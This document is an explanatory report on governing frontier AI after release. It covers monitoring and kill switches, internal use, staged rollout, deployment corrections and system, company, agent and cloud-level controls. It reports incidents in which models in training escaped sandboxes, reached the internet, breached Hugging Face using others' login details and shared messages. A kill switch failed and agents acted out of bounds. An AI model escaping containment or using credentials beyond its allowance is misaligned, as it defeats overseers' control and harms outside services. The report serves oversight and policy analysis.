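Good monitoring can make up for some weaknesses in a sandbox. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the models' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That test favored the system, though, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. An escape in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

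Detecting an escape helps only if someone can stop the model. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes an incident on September 20 in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the same date for the escape and reports that OpenAI halted training and tests of its most capable models for 11 days. The company now has a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is part of the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own switch.

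### Use inside the company

Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that an employee might misuse such a model, an outsider might steal it, or the model might act harmfully on its own. Staff may give the model access to the company's code and messages, which is more access than many customers would give it.

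In April 2025, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* called the governance of internal use a "critical blind spot". Lawmakers have since paid it more attention. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all require developers to plan for risks from internal use. But outsiders can't try an unreleased model, so they depend even more on what the company tells them.

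OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of the system. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These changes are sensible, but the company still conducts the reviews itself.

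### When the test result is the hazard

Testing a model can be dangerous even if the model is perfectly contained. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

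Knowledge of the weaknesses is dangerous even if no model escapes. Deleting the models wouldn't remove the weaknesses or stop another developer's model from finding them. AISI found that the best recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap in mathematics is similar, which nobody has shown, defenders may have little time to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of over several years.

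Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend this research. The companies reply that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their argument is fairly strong for cryptography, where a replacement already exists and early warning gives people time to adopt it. It would be much weaker for a test that produced the design of a new pathogen, because there might be no defence to prepare.

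### Releasing a model in stages

A company can release a model to a small group first, as with the restricted access to Mythos Preview and to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. This limits the possible harm, but it also limits how much the developer learns.

Suppose one user in 5,000 would stumble on a way to bring out a certain latent ability. With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

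1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 18%

With 20,000 users it is about 98%. A first month with 1,000 users and no reports would therefore be only weak evidence that the model lacks this ability. Vetted security researchers should do better than ordinary users, because they know where to look and will usually report what they find. But they may share habits and miss the same things, so the later stages should add different kinds of people as well as more people.

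At each stage, the developer needs to monitor both the model's users and developments elsewhere. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards, research papers and software sites for new ways to improve a model's performance. If a new scaffold suddenly raises scores on a programming test, the developer can rerun its dangerous-capability tests with that scaffold. Retesting after such a discovery makes more sense than waiting for a fixed date, but following public sources won't reveal methods that attackers keep secret.

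### Correcting a model that people already use

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of correction a developer can make if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It draws on the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. The last column of the table gives an obvious way around each correction.

| Correction | Example | How a determined user might get around it |
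|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can use the model | Block an account, or serve only approved customers | Open or steal another account |
| Limit how often people can use it | Cap the number of outputs per hour | Spread the work over several accounts |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, or shorten the text the model can take in | Reword the request or split it up |
| Restrict what people may use it for | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Lie about the purpose |
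| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from the market or delete it | Switch to another developer's model |

Usage limits work well for abilities that need a lot of inference compute. If an attack takes 50 million tokens and each account can use 2.5 million a day, an attacker with one account needs 20 days, which gives monitors more time to notice the attack. An attacker with 20 accounts might finish in one day, so the developer has to look for coordinated accounts.

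O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises its hourly limit because users asked for it. Software agents that used to stall every hour now work properly, and start-ups sell them widely. Then journalists discover that people are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It had released a latent ability by relaxing a commercial restriction, and could remove that ability by restoring the restriction, without changing the model's parameters.

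Correcting a model quickly takes preparation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide beforehand what would trigger a correction and who can order it, and to reserve the right in their contracts to make corrections. Customers need a fallback, since a hospital that has built a model into its daily work can't simply do without it. After an incident, the developer repairs the model, restores the service and uses what it learned to improve its monitoring.

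Developers may hesitate to correct a released model because doing so can lose them money and damage their reputation. A company that withdraws a model on weak evidence may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers may also get too many alerts to follow up. Fladgate mentions an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had acted out of bounds. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents help a little, since they make it harder to delay a correction without telling anyone, but most of those incidents will never count as serious.

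### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Drug regulators have long accepted that testing before approval misses some dangers. A trial with 3,000 patients may show no case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, by the same rule of three that applies to language models. So doctors and manufacturers keep reporting suspected side effects after approval, and regulators look for patterns in the reports. They can then add a warning, limit who may take the drug or have it withdrawn. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, about five years after its approval in the United States, because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

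Much of this also applies to a model that runs on the developer's servers. The developer has one advantage over Merck, because it can see how people use its product and change it for everyone within hours. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update faster than most drug recalls happen.

The comparison with drug recalls fails for open-weight models, because nobody can recall parameters once they are published. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their framework because its restrictions are largely unenforceable on them.

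Harm from a model can also be sudden. The first clear sign that a model can help shut down a power grid might be a blackout, whereas a drug's side effects usually appear one patient at a time, so early cases can serve as a warning that protects later patients. Attackers also don't report their successes, as a patient with chest pains would. And a model can become more capable after release as people find better ways to use it, while a drug's effects stay much the same. Surveillance after release therefore works best for harms that are frequent and individually small, such as bad medical advice, and can't replace testing for rare and enormous ones.

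### Rules for the systems built on a model

If a correction to the model comes too late or doesn't reach every copy, other controls have to limit the damage. Goemans and colleagues describe several that apply outside the model. Most of the group work for Google DeepMind, which might benefit if some duties moved to other companies.

System governance puts duties on companies that build products around a model. Most of these products, such as language-learning apps, add little to what the model can do, and Goemans and colleagues see no need for their makers to test for catastrophic risks. But a company that builds a hacking or programming agent much more capable than the underlying model should test it and add safeguards. The company knows its scaffold, which the model's developer may never have seen, so it is better placed to find an ability that only appears with that scaffold.

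The main objections are the burden and the difficulty of finding the few products that matter among thousands. A regulator could start with products that beat their base model by a wide margin on public tests. This would still miss a scaffold that someone posts online for free, because there may be no company behind it to regulate.

### Rules for the company

Entity governance, or entity-based regulation, applies to the organisation that develops or deploys the models. Goemans and colleagues cite Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-based regulation in frontier AI governance* (2025) for the idea of shifting attention from individual models to these organisations. Regulators would look at who makes decisions about risk, whether staff can report problems, and what the company rewards. In a stricter version, a company would need to register or get permission before doing frontier work.

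This approach suits latent capabilities well because it doesn't require anybody to know what a model can do. It can also cover models that the company never releases. The Hugging Face incident supports it, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, but these did not lead the right people to stop the tests. An auditor who asked what happens after an alert might have found that weakness, which no evaluation of the model would have revealed.

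However, a company can satisfy such rules with a safety committee, a reporting channel and a policy document, and still make poor decisions. OpenAI already had a safety framework and an advisory group in July. Inspectors would learn more from staging an incident than from reading the policy. For example, they could plant a false alert and time how long it takes someone to stop a test. Licences could also protect large companies from new competitors, and rules on companies do little about open-weight models that thousands of unconnected people alter and share.

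### Rules for agents

Agent governance covers what people delegate to AI agents and how agents interact. An agent might have a unique identity, narrow permissions and an approved way of communicating, so that others can trace its actions and refuse its requests. Goemans and colleagues also want to test several agents together, since a group may fail or collude in ways that testing a single agent would miss. The message-sharing in July is a good reason to run such tests.

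But an identity system constrains only the agents that use it. The models in the July incident used other people's login details, and someone running an open-weight model privately could choose not to give it an identity. Permissions are more useful if the service an agent is trying to use enforces them. A bank, for example, can refuse every unidentified agent without knowing which model it runs on or what that model can do.

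### Monitoring by cloud providers

Many users run models on computers rented from cloud companies. These companies could check who their customers are, scan some of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual amounts of computation. In principle, this could reveal someone who is running a model for a very long time to draw out a hidden ability, even if the model is open-weight and its developer can't control it.

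But the computation may not look unusual. Even the long hacking attempts in AISI's tests cost only about $10 on average, which would hardly stand out on a company's cloud bill. Scanning customers' activity is more informative, but it threatens their privacy and may break contracts or the law.

The privacy problem is worse because attackers are rare. A hypothetical cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are attackers. Its monitor flags 90% of attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else, which comes to nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to an attacker. If a second, independent signal flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, about eight attackers and ten innocent customers will trigger both.

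Goemans and colleagues therefore consider a combination of signals most promising. A company might open a customer's records only if a scan finds suspicious content, computation jumps at the same time, and the customer has no verified reason for the work. They admit that nobody has studied in depth whether this is legal, affordable or technically possible. This approach would also miss attackers who own their chips.

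### Preparing the rest of society

Societal resilience means helping people withstand and recover from harm that the other controls fail to prevent. For example, hospitals can repair their software faster, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Such defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including one that nobody has tested, and often work against attackers who don't use AI. They suit latent capabilities because defenders only need to know which kinds of attack are plausible, not which model will make them possible or when.

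The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If new weaknesses turn up at a steady rate, about a sixth as many will be open to attackers at any moment. The government also plans procedures for containing incidents with AI agents and supporting the people affected.

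Critics might object that these measures, together with the controls on systems, companies, agents and cloud computing, spread money and attention too thinly. Goemans and colleagues accept that some may be unworkable, but argue that waiting until rules on models have clearly failed would leave everyone unprepared. Their argument is probably right for resilience at least, since much of it would be worth paying for anyway.

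Correction after release takes time, and the organisations that have to pay for it are often not the ones that build the models. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk, and many of them run equipment they can't replace in a few months.
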